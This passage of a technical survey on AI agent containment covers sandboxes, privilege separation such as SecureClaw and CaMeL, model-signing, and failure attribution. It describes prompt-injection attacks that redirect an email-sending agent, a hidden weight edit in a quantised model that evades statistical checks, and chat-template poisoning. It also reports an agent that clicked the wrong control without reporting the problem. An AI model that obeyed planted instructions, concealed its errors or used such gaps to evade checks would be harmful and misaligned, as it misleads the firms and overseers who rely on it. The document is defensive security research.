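These barriers do not control which outside services the program can use, so engineers also remove its direct network connection and route its traffic through a *network proxy* outside the sandbox, which allows only requests to approved addresses. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* points out that approving an address also approves every function available there. If the proxy lets the agent reach the firm's mail provider, the agent may be able to email anyone.

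A *credential broker* gives finer control. It holds the real passwords and keys and adds them to requests it has checked, so the agent never has them. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes one for the web version of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Inside the sandbox, the agent has only a limited credential for the broker. When the agent submits code, the broker checks this credential and the destination, attaches the real key, and forwards the request to the code-hosting site GitHub.

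### What isolation costs in speed

Two papers allow a comparison of the three kinds of sandbox. *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025), which presents a rival system called Edera, measured start-up times. *Are Unikernels Ready for Serverless on the Edge?* (2024) measured how long a program took to read a 50-mebibyte file.

| Test | Ordinary container | gVisor | Firecracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | 0.57 s | 0.68 s | 2.42 s |
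| Reading the file | 87 ms | about 160 ms | 123 ms |

Firecracker took the longest to start but read the file faster than gVisor, so the better choice depends partly on whether the agent starts many short-lived sandboxes or reads many files. Other tests found different slowdowns. *Caging the Agents* (2026), on a healthcare deployment, reports that gVisor added about 20% to 40% to sequential file reads and 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection. Twenty connections would therefore add at most 0.1 seconds to a run, compared with 0.5 to 3 seconds for each model response. *A Fresh Look at the Architecture and Performance of Contemporary Isolation Platforms* (2021) reports that gVisor reached at best half the disk speed of other platforms.

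Loading the software an agent needs can take much longer than isolating the agent. *Readie* (2026) found that a sandbox whose software was not yet on the machine took 17.4 seconds to become ready, including 15.0 seconds of downloading and unpacking. Restoring a snapshot, a saved copy of a sandbox with its software already loaded, took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds. A firm can't always prepare the right snapshot, because agents loaded new packages after their first turn in 30.8% of the sessions studied. Each new package also changes the configuration mid-run, so anyone repeating the run needs a record of the change.

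Lighter sandboxes avoid most of the slowdown. *Sandlock* (2026) uses Linux kernel features that need no administrator rights to confine programs. In a test with the database Redis, 99% of requests finished within 0.51 milliseconds, compared with 0.49 without a sandbox. When Redis ran in Docker, a container system, it handled about 76% as many requests per second as it did without a sandbox. *AgentBound* (2025) found that sandboxing the programs that supply an agent's tools added a few hundred milliseconds at start-up and little afterwards.

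### Letting the agent draft but not send

The agent that misdirected the contract could both choose an address and send the file. Ma and Schmid (2026), in *SecureClaw*, separate these powers. In their design, adapted here to the firm, the email would go through four steps:

1. The agent asks for the contract. A gateway stores the file and gives the agent a reference number and a short summary.
2. The agent proposes sending that reference to an address.
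3. The gateway adds the employee's identity and the session, and a policy engine checks the complete request. Its approval covers only that recipient, file version and session.
4. A separate service, the *executor*, checks that the approval matches the request, is recent and has not been used before. It then retrieves the contract and sends it. No other component can call the email service.

If the agent changes the recipient after step 3, the executor refuses to send. Ma and Schmid tested this with 25 attempts to tamper with or misuse approvals, and the executor rejected all 25 while accepting all four legitimate requests. The design also helps with privacy, because the agent's log can hold a reference instead of a second copy of the contract.

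Whether this would have stopped the misdirected email depends on the policy. An employee who had to approve the exact address would at least have had a chance to notice the mistake. But if the policy let the agent send contracts to any outside address, the executor would have sent the email.

Ma and Schmid's results show the same limitation. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do tasks such as handling email and payments while attackers plant instructions in what the agents read. Attacks succeeded in 31.5% of 629 cases against an undefended agent and in only four cases against SecureClaw. The policy permitted all four actions, and in three of them the attacker had chosen the target.

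When there was no attack, SecureClaw's protection reduced the number of ordinary tasks completed from 68 of 97 to 59. With attacks present, SecureClaw completed more tasks than the undefended agent, 56.6% against 47.2%. A blocked agent can sometimes recover if the executor suggests a safe alternative, such as saving a draft for approval. On a sample of 50 tasks from another benchmark, these suggestions raised completion from 70% to 86% without letting any attacks through.

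### How restriction narrows the possible causes

The executor's log can cover every email the agent sends, because the agent can send email only through the executor. If the log is complete, an email that isn't in it did not come from the agent.

Restrictions can rule out several explanations for the misdirected contract:

| Possible cause | Restriction that would rule it out |
|---|---|
| An add-on sent the file by itself | Only the executor can reach the mail service |
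| Someone or something changed the address after approval | The executor sends only the exact request that the policy engine approved |
| The model made the address up | The executor accepts only entries selected from the address book |
| A planted instruction changed the recipient | The component that selects the recipient cannot read documents, and the executor accepts no address taken from one |

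With all four restrictions in place, the investigator could concentrate on the address book, the employee's request and the model's choice of entry. An outdated entry or an ambiguous name could still cause the same mistake.

The investigator also needs evidence that the restrictions were in force on Tuesday and covered the right components. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's built-in sandbox confines the commands the agent runs, but its file tools and add-on tool servers run outside it. An investigator who assumed the sandbox covered everything could wrongly rule out the component at fault. Sandboxes have also failed, including in 2026 incidents that began in test environments.

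### Separating the plan from untrusted text

An executor can check whether a request has approval, but not whether planted text led the agent to make it. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, deals with this by limiting what the planning model can read. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. A planning model sees the employee's request and writes a short program to find the contract, look up the lawyer's address and send the file there. A second model extracts information from documents but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its sources and the people allowed to read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the firm's policies.

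A planted instruction in the contract can't add another email to the program, because the planning model never reads the contract. It could still change an address that the second model extracts from a document, so the firm also needs a policy on where recipients' addresses may come from. An investigator could also use the labels to tell whether the stranger's address came from the address book or a document.

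Ma and Schmid ran CaMeL on AgentDojo through their own adapter. CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while the undefended agent completed 68. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) also reports that, on AgentDojo's banking tasks, CaMeL with its policies switched on blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks. Both papers present competing designs, and Ma and Schmid's main tests used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so these results may understate what CaMeL can do with a stronger model.

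*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) tested newer models on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks. CaMeL lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most failures occurred because the planning model has to write its program before it sees any data, and the program can't add a step if the data shows that one is needed.

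In several runs, an agent could not find the requested data and returned similar data instead, such as data for a different machine or time period, and the program carried on regardless. CaMeL could likewise send a contract to the wrong person if the lawyer is missing from the address book and the search returns someone with a similar name.

Peters-Gill and colleagues also developed a successor, Multi-CaMeL, for systems in which one agent delegates to others. When CaMeL runs on each agent separately, one agent can still include text from a document in its instructions to another. Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and data separately and keeps the labels attached to the data. In 949 test cases per model, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average with no defence, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents and never with Multi-CaMeL.

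The models behind this average differed widely. Attacks succeeded in 36.1% of cases against an undefended GPT-4.1, but in 1.5% against Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. CaMeL could add little security to the newest models on these tests, but the AssetOpsBench results suggest that they would still complete noticeably fewer tasks with it. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger attacks might succeed and cite a large public competition in which attackers beat every frontier model tested.

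Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, checks the program before any tool runs. If a firm requires approval before an email is sent outside the firm, CaMeLoT can reject a program that has no approval step and show the planning model which path breaks the rule. It may also reject safe programs, because the paths it checks through a loop include some that cannot occur.

### Approval fatigue

The firm's policy relies on an employee to catch a wrong address, but people who approve many requests tend to stop reading them. Anthropic reported that users approved roughly 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so these rates alone do not prove that users were careless.

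Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had less to lose than an employee would because they were not working on their own projects. Anthropic also published the results to explain why it was making the classifier the default. Even so, if the employee had already approved 59 requests that day, his approval of the stranger's address is weak evidence that he read it.

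A sandbox reduces permission requests because the agent can act freely within it. Anthropic reports that these requests fell by 84% in its internal use of Claude Code's sandbox. It is less clear whether users read the remaining requests more carefully. They do seem to examine plans more closely than individual actions, rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval but only 3% of requests for individual actions. The firm might therefore get more meaningful approvals by showing the employee a whole plan, including the recipient.

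### Configuration and shared accounts

Engineers have to specify what an agent may do before a sandbox can replace approvals. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring. To use SecureClaw, a firm has to identify every service that can act on the outside world and every field containing sensitive data. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to document each tool's output format in advance for CaMeL, because the planning model writes code to process results it has not seen.

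Users may also loosen the rules to avoid interruptions. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created rules to approve some commands automatically, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. An investigator therefore needs the settings used in the session as well as the firm's standard ones.

Privilege separation can also make it harder to tell who acted. If one executor sends every agent's email, the mail gateway may record all of it under the same *service account* (a login that belongs to a program). Tallam notes that existing policy engines typically keep only the most recent caller in a chain of delegation, which here would always be the executor. SecureClaw avoids this by including the employee and session in every request. Anthropic's desktop agent, Cowork, gives each virtual machine a separate token for each session,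 and administrators can revoke that token without affecting the user's own access.

### Effects on detection, adjudication and operating cost

Restrictions can help people notice a problem immediately. Claude Code, for example, alerts the user when the agent tries to reach something outside its sandbox. But isolation can also hide activity, as Anthropic found when its customers' security software could not monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring. The attack tests measured how many harmful actions a system blocked, not how soon anyone noticed the rest.

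SecureClaw's tampering tests are the most relevant evidence for adjudication because they suggest that an email sent by the executor matches the request that the policy engine approved. This match does not establish why the agent made the request. Anthropic warns that if planted text leads an agent to take a permitted action, the log records only a successful, authorized call. CaMeL's labels could help here if the firm kept them, but CaMeL's tests measured completed tasks and blocked attacks, not whether investigators reached the right verdict.

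The added delay is usually small. SecureClaw's policy check took about 15 milliseconds, not much more than a logging gateway adds. It took 149 milliseconds when two separate services shared the decision. Token use can increase much more. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which extends CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, reports that the defended agent used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended one, and 6.57 times as many with an additional consensus check.

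The tasks that a restricted agent fails to complete may cost a firm more than either of these. In Ma and Schmid's AgentDojo tests, for every 100 ordinary tasks that the undefended agent completed, an agent with SecureClaw completed 87 and one with CaMeL completed 43. A firm would have to pay staff to do the rest, or relax the restrictions.

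## Measurements of provenance attestations

Sandboxes and separated permissions can narrow the source of a failure to one component, but an investigator still has to establish whether it was the component the firm had approved. Suppose the firm with the misdirected contract runs an openly released language model on its own machines and wants to know whether anyone has altered or replaced the model's files since it approved them in June. The firm can check the files against a signed provenance attestation.

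### From hash to verification

A released model is a folder of files containing the weights, the settings and some text templates. Making and using an attestation for it takes five steps:

1. The developer hashes every file in the folder.
2. The developer writes a statement that lists the files with their hashes, names the type of claim, and then makes the claim itself.
3. The developer signs the statement.
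4. The developer publishes the signature in a public, append-only log.
5. Before loading the model, the firm hashes its own copy, compares the hashes with the statement, and checks the signature, the signer's identity and the log entry.

If the hashes don't match, the firm knows that its files differ from the developer's, though not who changed them.

Different projects cover different steps. In-toto fixes the format of the statement so any checking program can read it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) specifies what a statement about a software build should contain. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) lists these contents as the builder's identity, the instructions and parameters, the environment variables, and the hashes of the components used. Sigstore handles signing and the public log. It issues short-lived keys tied to an account the developer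 already has, so the developer doesn't need to guard a secret key for years. The model-signing specification from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) adapts this approach to models by hashing each file in the model's folder and signing the result.

The signing of AI models has spread faster than the checking of those signatures. According to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), the chip maker NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue in the OpenSSF format, but operators still have to set up signature checks on downloaded models manually. Red Hat, a software company, distributes a tool that checks signatures before a model server starts, but only on servers the operator has labelled for it.

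A signature also protects only the files it covers. A chat template, for example, wraps the user's request in other text before the model reads it. If the developer signs only the weights, an attacker could add an instruction to the template and the weights would still pass verification. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that exploits this gap. It fails if the developer signs the whole folder and the operator verifies it when the model runs. The paper reports that this rarely happens on open model-sharing sites, where people treat templates as code that anyone may edit.

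### Bills of materials

A *bill of materials* is a list of a system's components. The two common formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, began with ordinary software and now also cover models, datasets and settings. If researchers discover a flaw in an add-on, a firm can search its lists for every agent that includes that add-on.

The list does not record how those components got there. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that adds a package to a program. The bill of materials would include the package, but not the session in which the agent added it or whether a person reviewed the change. Kainan and Hershman, who work at the software company JFrog, propose a signed record that links each change to the logs of the sessions behind it. Their paper describes the design but doesn't report on its use.

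An investigator also needs to know where the entries came from. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026) describes a tool that marks each entry as declared, inferred or unresolved. A firm's list that merely repeats the supplier's account of its model adds no independent evidence.

### The cost of hashing a model

A computer has to read an entire file to hash it, which takes time when the file is large. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that an ordinary processor took up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters that occupied 8.6 gigabytes in the tests. At that rate, a 100-gigabyte model would take about five minutes.

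The Sentry system hashes the model on the GPU, where the model has to be loaded anyway. It uses a Merkle tree, so thousands of small processors can hash different blocks at once. The largest speedup over an ordinary processor was 269 times, with SHA-3, a hash function that ordinary processors compute slowly. With the widely used SHA-256, for which many processors have special instructions, the speedup was at most 30 times on the same GPU and 52 times on a data-centre GPU. Signing the result took another 9 milliseconds, and the signed statement was 558 bytes long.

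Datasets are harder, because training programs shuffle them and an ordinary hash depends on the order of the data. Sentry hashes each example separately and adds the hashes together, which gives the same total in any order. It keeps a separate total for each data provider. Gan and Ghodsi tested this on 50,000 small images and 40,000 short texts, loading 32 at a time:

| Dataset | Share of data-processing time spent on authentication, ordinary processor | Same share with Sentry |
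|---|---|---|
| Images | 41% | 13% |
| Texts | 76% | 5% |

Storing a hash for every example took 5% to 6.5% more space. Increasing the number of data providers from one to 128 added 15% to the authentication time.

GPT2-XL is small by current standards. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) estimates that GPUs could cut the time to verify a 100-gigabyte model from minutes to seconds. This is plausible, since the connection it describes carries 32 gigabytes per second and could deliver such a model to the GPU in about three seconds. The paper's estimates for ordinary processors are less consistent. It gives several minutes for a 100-gigabyte model, but its figure of 50 to 100 hours for 10,000 models of 50 gigabytes each works out to 36 to 72 seconds per 100 gigabytes.

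Five minutes hardly matters to a firm that loads its model once a week, but it matters more to a service that starts new servers whenever demand rises, or to an operator who wants to repeat the check often. Spoczynski and Melara also give a security reason for checking the model on the GPU. If one processor checks the model and then passes it to another, an attacker with access to the machine may be able to change it in between.

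### Signed weights and quantised copies

Many people who run open models on their own machines use a *quantised* copy of the weights that the developer released. The copy stores each weight in fewer bits, often about four instead of sixteen, so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. Usually someone other than the developer makes the copy. Its bytes differ from the original's, so the developer's signature doesn't cover it.

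The person who made a quantised copy of a model can sign it, but *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that someone who had planted a backdoor could sign the altered copy just as validly. To link the copy to the signed weights, a checker has to quantise those weights again and compare the hashes. Similar checks work well for ordinary software. In continuous tests, rebuilding gives identical files for over 96% of the packages in Debian, a version of Linux.

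Liu and Tsai investigated whether an outsider could do this for quantised models. In August 2026 they took the 200 most-downloaded repositories in GGUF, a common format for quantised models, from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Two contained no model weights. In the other 198, they looked for the original weights, the version of the quantising software, any calibration data, and some record of the *build environment*, such as the compiler and processor type.

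None of the 198 met all four requirements. The original weights and calibration data were available for up to 148, and 19 of the publishers' descriptions named the software release. But no file or description recorded the compiler, the processor type or the arithmetic setting that turned out to matter, and GGUF has no field for them.

The score of zero reflects missing records and does not show whether rebuilding is possible. Liu and Tsai tested this by trying to rebuild eight files from four repositories, all by one publisher that had released unusually full information.

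| What they used | Files rebuilt exactly |
|---|---|
| The publisher's weights, calibration data and description | 1 of 8 |
| The same, plus the storage format of each part of the model and one compiler setting | 7 of 8 on x86 processors, 5 of 8 on Arm processors |

The compiler setting determines whether a processor rounds once or twice when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Near a tie, this can change the scale chosen for a block of weights, and therefore the stored bytes. With single rounding switched off, four types of quantised file were identical on both kinds of processor. In the one quality test, switching it off worsened the model's score at predicting text by 0.06%, too little to distinguish from chance. The eighth file came from an older software release whose results depended on the exact processor, and none of the six setups tested matched it.

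The calibration data caused a further problem. These data record which weights matter most when the model processes sample text. Liu and Tsai recomputed them from the same text, but none of the 186 entries matched the original exactly. Using the recomputed version changed 141 of the model's 335 blocks of weights. A publisher therefore has to release the calibration data themselves, not just a description of how to produce them.

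A checker could accept small differences, as tolerance-based checks of a model's answers do, but an attacker could then hide edits among them. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, about two million small, evenly spread edits could pass as ordinary variation between build environments. Liu and Tsai needed far fewer edits for a targeted attack, in which they slightly changed the numbers that represent a single word. The model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of their statistical checks caught the change.

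Checking a random sample has a similar weakness. If an attacker alters *m* of a file's *N* blocks and a checker rebuilds *k* of them, the chance of finding an alteration is at most *km/N*. If the attacker alters ten of a million blocks and the checker rebuilds 10,000, the chance is at most 10%.

Liu and Tsai therefore recommend exact rebuilding. Whoever quantises a model would sign a list of everything that went into the copy, including the hash of the original weights, the calibration data and the build settings. Independent rebuilders would repeat the quantisation and publish their results in a public log. Rebuilding would not expose a developer who had designed the original weights to misbehave only after quantisation, because an honest rebuild would reproduce the same behaviour.

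The trial covered one publisher's files and one quantising program, so the success rate may not hold elsewhere. Liu and Tsai studied only downloadable files, not hosted services. A supplier that signed its full weights but served a compressed version would create the same gap, and its customers would have no file to hash.

### Attestations about training data

A developer can also make signed claims about the data used to train a model. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes recording the name, version and hash of each dataset, how the developer sampled from it, the training code and settings, and the hashes of the resulting files. The signed record would apply only to that exact model.

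Hashing a dataset makes later changes detectable. Some datasets are lists of web addresses, and Gan and Ghodsi cite research showing that an attacker could buy an expired domain on such a list and replace its contents. Hashes taken when the dataset was compiled would expose the replacement. They would not show whether whoever compiled it had permission to use the material. Even an attestation that states a licence does not establish that the person who granted it owned the rights.

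Developers have often offered much weaker claims. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) observed that they tended to describe their training data in general terms that nobody could verify. *ExclaveFL* (2024) noted that outsiders typically had to accept claims about training based on the developer's reputation.

A checker can test such a claim by repeating part of the training. In a method called *proof of learning*, the developer saves the weights at intervals and records the data used in each interval. The checker retrains from one saved point on the recorded data and compares the result with the next saved point. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) points out that repeating every interval amounts to training the whole model again. A checker who can't afford that has to sample intervals, and could easily miss a small amount of undeclared data. If the developer used a forbidden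 dataset in one of 1,000 intervals, a checker who repeated 20 at random would have a 2% chance of including that interval.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, consider the broader problem of *proof of training data*, meaning any protocol that lets a developer convince a checker that certain data produced a given set of weights. They add two tests. In the first, the developer commits to the random seed before training, so it cannot choose a convenient one afterwards. The second uses the fact that models tend to fit data unusually well for a short time after training on it. If a developer claims to have just trained on a document but the saved weights show no such effect, the claim is doubtful. In experiments, the tests caught a wide variety of attacks, including all those then known from research on proof of learning.

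These methods do not suit every kind of training. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that the protocol by Choi and colleagues requires the developer to know the data in advance. This rules out reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. The paper also treats proving that a developer did *not* use a given dataset as an open problem. An author whose licence forbids training would want such proof.

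Repeating the training may also give different weights because of rounding. Hatta observes that even a developer who released all 17 components in the Linux Foundation's openness framework could not guarantee that others would get an identical model. And a developer may be reluctant to give a checker the saved weights, which are commercially valuable.

### Trusted hardware and zero-knowledge proofs

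A firm that uses a hosted model may want evidence of which model produced a particular answer. *Trusted hardware* can provide it by running a program in a protected area of memory and signing a statement about what was loaded there. A *zero-knowledge proof* gives mathematical evidence that a computation produced a certain result, without revealing secret inputs such as the model's weights.

| | Trusted hardware | Zero-knowledge proof |
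|---|---|---|
| What the firm has to trust | The chip, its firmware and the system that certifies its keys | The mathematics and the software that checks the proof |
| Extra cost | Protecting memory and signing the statement, while the model runs normally | At least 10,000 times the original computation, by Arun and colleagues' estimate |
| Main weaknesses | Attackers may alter the firmware, imitate the chip or extract its keys | The cost, and mistakes in the description of what the supplier has to prove |

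If proving an answer takes 10,000 times the computation of producing it, an answer that took one second to produce would need nearly three hours to prove on the same hardware. Generating a zero-knowledge proof for every answer from a large model is therefore impractical, though a firm might pay for one in an important dispute. Trusted hardware is more realistic for routine use, but users must trust the manufacturer. The design by Spoczynski and Melara, who work at Intel, treats the host's operating system, storage and network as untrusted, but relies on Intel's processor and on certificate authorities. Its full protection for GPUs also depended on an Intel feature that was not yet available. Gan and Ghodsi note that NVIDIA already supports protected computing on two generations of its GPUs.

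Zero-knowledge proofs can also support audits of confidential training data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which a developer commits to a dataset and model weights and proves that training on the dataset produced the weights. An auditor can later request a calculation on the data, such as the number of documents from a particular publisher, without seeing the documents. The survey describes work on proofs of training as early-stage. One of its examples can prove that a developer trained a model under fairness constraints, but only for decision trees, which are far simpler than language models.

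### When the signed statement is false

A signed attestation, like a signed log entry, can be false or incomplete, as Kainan and Hershman acknowledge. According to Koch, a build record may be good evidence of how someone made a file, but it can't show that the file meets the firm's requirements, and a bill of materials can't show that anyone approved the system.

Even so, a signed false statement is useful in a dispute. Suppose the supplier signed a statement on Monday that it was serving version 5 of its model, but its deployment records show that version 6 had replaced it on Sunday. The supplier cannot deny making the claim or substitute a vaguer one, so the firm only has to prove that the claim was false. If the supplier had merely put the version number on a web page, the firm would first have to prove what the page said on Monday. The entry in the public log also shows whether the supplier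 made its statement before or after the contract went wrong.

Separate signatures can help to divide responsibility. Spoczynski and Melara argue that when several organisations contribute to a model and only one signs it, investigators struggle to tell whose contribution caused a fault. If the data provider, the developer and the company that quantised the model each sign their own work, investigators can compare each party's claim with the file it passed on.

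The signature would not have helped the firm notice that the supplier's statement was false. The firm's software would have verified the signature on Monday and reported no problem. To discover this, someone would have had to compare the statement with other evidence, such as the deployment records.

### Effects on detection, adjudication and operating cost

Checking a signed hash can stop the operator from loading an altered model, but none of these papers measured how often operators encounter altered models or how long the alterations go unnoticed. Tan and colleagues plan to use known malicious models to test a checkpoint that allows, quarantines or blocks each incoming file, but have not yet published results.

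Most of the evidence on adjudication comes from Liu and Tsai's attempts to rebuild files, which give reason to avoid hasty accusations. In a separate trial on a small model, they made four honest copies from the publisher's own weights and calibration data. This produced three different versions, none of which matched the published file. Without a record of the build environment, an investigator could not have told whether the publisher had tampered with the model or just used a different computer.

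Hashing and signing take little computation compared with running a model, at least at the sizes Gan and Ghodsi tested. Staff time is harder to estimate. Tan and colleagues intend to count how often their checkpoint stops harmless files and how many exceptions staff have to grant. A firm that accepted only quantised models with complete build records would have to reject or make an exception for all 198 popular repositories that Liu and Tsai examined.

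## Experiments on finding the cause of a failure from its record

Even if every file matches the version the firm approved, somebody still has to work out from the record where a failed run went wrong. *Failure attribution* means using that record to identify the responsible component and the decisive step. Since 2025, researchers have tested how well software can do this, mostly on *multi-agent systems*, in which agents with different roles, such as planning, web browsing and coding, pass work to one another.

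### The Who&When benchmark

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, May 2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark, which contains 184 failures by 127 systems that were trying to answer research questions. A step is decisive if correcting the mistake made there would have turned the failure into a success. If several steps qualify, the earliest one counts. Suppose the firm's agent picked the stranger's entry at step 3 and sent the contract at step 5. Correcting either step would have saved the run, so step 3 is decisive.

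Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the failures, or about 27 minutes each. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels.

Zhang and colleagues then gave the logs to GPT-4o, a language model from 2024. It named the right component most often (53.5% of cases) when it read the whole log at once, and the right step most often (14.2%) when it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake. In short runs, reading the whole log found the right step about 13% of the time, which is worse than the 19% for a random choice. On logs of 93 to 130 steps, every method's step accuracy was close to zero.

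Current models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested two models from OpenAI and three from Anthropic. Its short runs average 9 steps and its long runs average 29.

| Model | Component, short runs | Step, short runs | Component, long runs | Step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 50.8% | 57.1% | 25.0% |
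| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1% | 42.9% | 67.9% | 28.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

The percentages are consistent with test sets of 63 short runs and 28 long ones, so Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 5 on long runs is a single run. The benchmark has been public for over a year, and some of it may be in the newer models' training data. The improvement is still too large to dismiss, as the best model now finds about half of the decisive steps in short runs and two in five in long ones.

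### What fuller records add

The Who&When logs record what each agent wrote but not what it received. If the mail agent's message contains the stranger's address, such a log may not show whether the agent misread the lawyer's address or received the wrong one. Chen, Wang and colleagues (*Seeing the Whole Elephant*, 2026) judged that developers could not reliably find the cause of at least 21% of the 184 failures from these logs.

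TraceElephant, a benchmark with fuller records, contains 220 failures from three systems: 85 from Captain-Agent, which assembles a new team of agents for each task; 91 from Magentic-One, which has a fixed team under an orchestrator; and 44 from SWE-Agent, a single coding agent whose planning and tool-use modules count as components. Software between each system and its language model recorded every request and reply. The records also include tool results, the agents' settings and the system's code.

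Three experts labelled the failures. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement before discussing their differences was 0.72 for components and 0.64 for steps. Experts may therefore also disagree about some of the cases the software got wrong.

The best method that used only the records let GPT-4o look up individual steps as it needed them. Given the correct answer to the original task, it named the right component in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. Without that answer, the figures fell to 59.1% and 26.1%. Chen and colleagues then removed parts of the record:

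| Record available to the method | Component accuracy | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| Without metadata (settings and system design) | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Without inputs | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Without either | 0.54 | 0.17 |

This is some of the best evidence that the content of a log affects how well the cause of a failure can be found, because the record changed while the failures, the model and the method stayed the same. Removing the inputs reduced step accuracy most. A firm that logs only its agents' replies therefore loses much of the information an investigator needs to find the mistake, though the investigator can often still tell which component made it.

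A second method could also rerun the system. It proposed up to three suspect steps, replayed the run up to each one, changed the request so that the model would avoid the suspected mistake, and watched the next three steps. Step accuracy, the share of cases in which the method found the decisive step, rose to 33.3%, a gain of about seven cases in 220. Component accuracy rose only to 66.7%.

Mistakes made early in a run were especially hard to find. In Magentic-One's runs, the software found 8% of the decisive steps that occurred in the first third of a run, 19% of those in the middle third and 52% of those in the last. A bad plan may do no visible harm until much later, whereas a failed web search leaves evidence straight away. The main tests used GPT-4o, so it is unclear how far these results apply to current models. A stronger model might infer some missing inputs or make better use of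 a full record.

### Failures with no single correct step

TraceElephant and Who&When can attribute the same failure to different steps. Suppose the firm had a second agent to check recipients, and that agent let the stranger's address through. Under Who&When's definition, the decisive step is the choice of address, because that was the earliest mistake whose correction would have saved the run. TraceElephant would attribute the failure to the checker, because the run was still recoverable until the checker missed the mistake. The record doesn't determine which definition to use, but a firm could decide beforehand by writing down which component is responsible for catching which mistakes.

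Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, argue that many failures have no single correct step at all. They re-examined 29 Who&When cases and considered the labels uncertain in 14, some of them for more than one reason:

- In nine cases, the system had made several separate attempts at the task, each with its own mistake.
- In five, two agents shared the fault. In one of these, the orchestrator told the browsing agent to click on a control that did not exist, and the browsing agent clicked on an unrelated one without reporting the problem.
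- In seven, the reviewers could find no clear error at the labelled step.

GPT-5 matched the labelled step in 53% of the certain cases but only 7% of the uncertain ones. The samples are small, but a low score on this benchmark reflects doubtful labels as well as poor diagnosis. On long runs, numbering the steps and including the annotators' guidance in the request raised GPT-4o's step accuracy from 6% to 24%.

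Ma and colleagues therefore test whether a proposed diagnosis leads to a repair. Their system, DoVer, divides a run into attempts and identifies a suspected mistake in each. It edits the plan or an instruction where the suspected mistake occurred and reruns the task from that point. This turned 18% of failures into successes on one set of research tasks and 28% on another, and it confirmed or refuted 30% to 60% of the proposed diagnoses.

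A successful repair is useful to a developer, but it does not prove what caused the failure. An instruction to confirm every address by telephone might have saved the contract even if the cause was an outdated address book. The second run might also have succeeded without the edit, because the model's answers vary.

In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied 536 failures from three multi-agent systems. The same failure recurred 68% of the time when they reran a failed task from the start, and 81% of the time when they replayed recorded results.

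They also compared ways of repairing the failures. Three methods that restarted the whole task, two of them with feedback on the failed answer, each repaired at most 6.9% of failures in up to three attempts. A single targeted edit, with everything before it held fixed, repaired 20.15%. Luck could explain some of those repairs, but probably not most.

Their annotators agreed more often than DoVer's findings might suggest. All three chose exactly the same point in the run in 74% of cases, and at least two did in 96%. They were looking for the earliest point, supported by evidence in the trace, where someone could usefully act. That may be easier to agree on than the cause of the whole failure.

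### Small models, probes and repeated decisions

Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *StepFinder*, trained a small model to find the step that caused a failure with less computation. StepFinder converts each step's text and the agent's identity into numbers, detects unusual changes along the run, and gives each step an error score. It slightly favours earlier steps when the scores are close. The training data were about 4,200 artificial failures on tasks that did not appear in the test.

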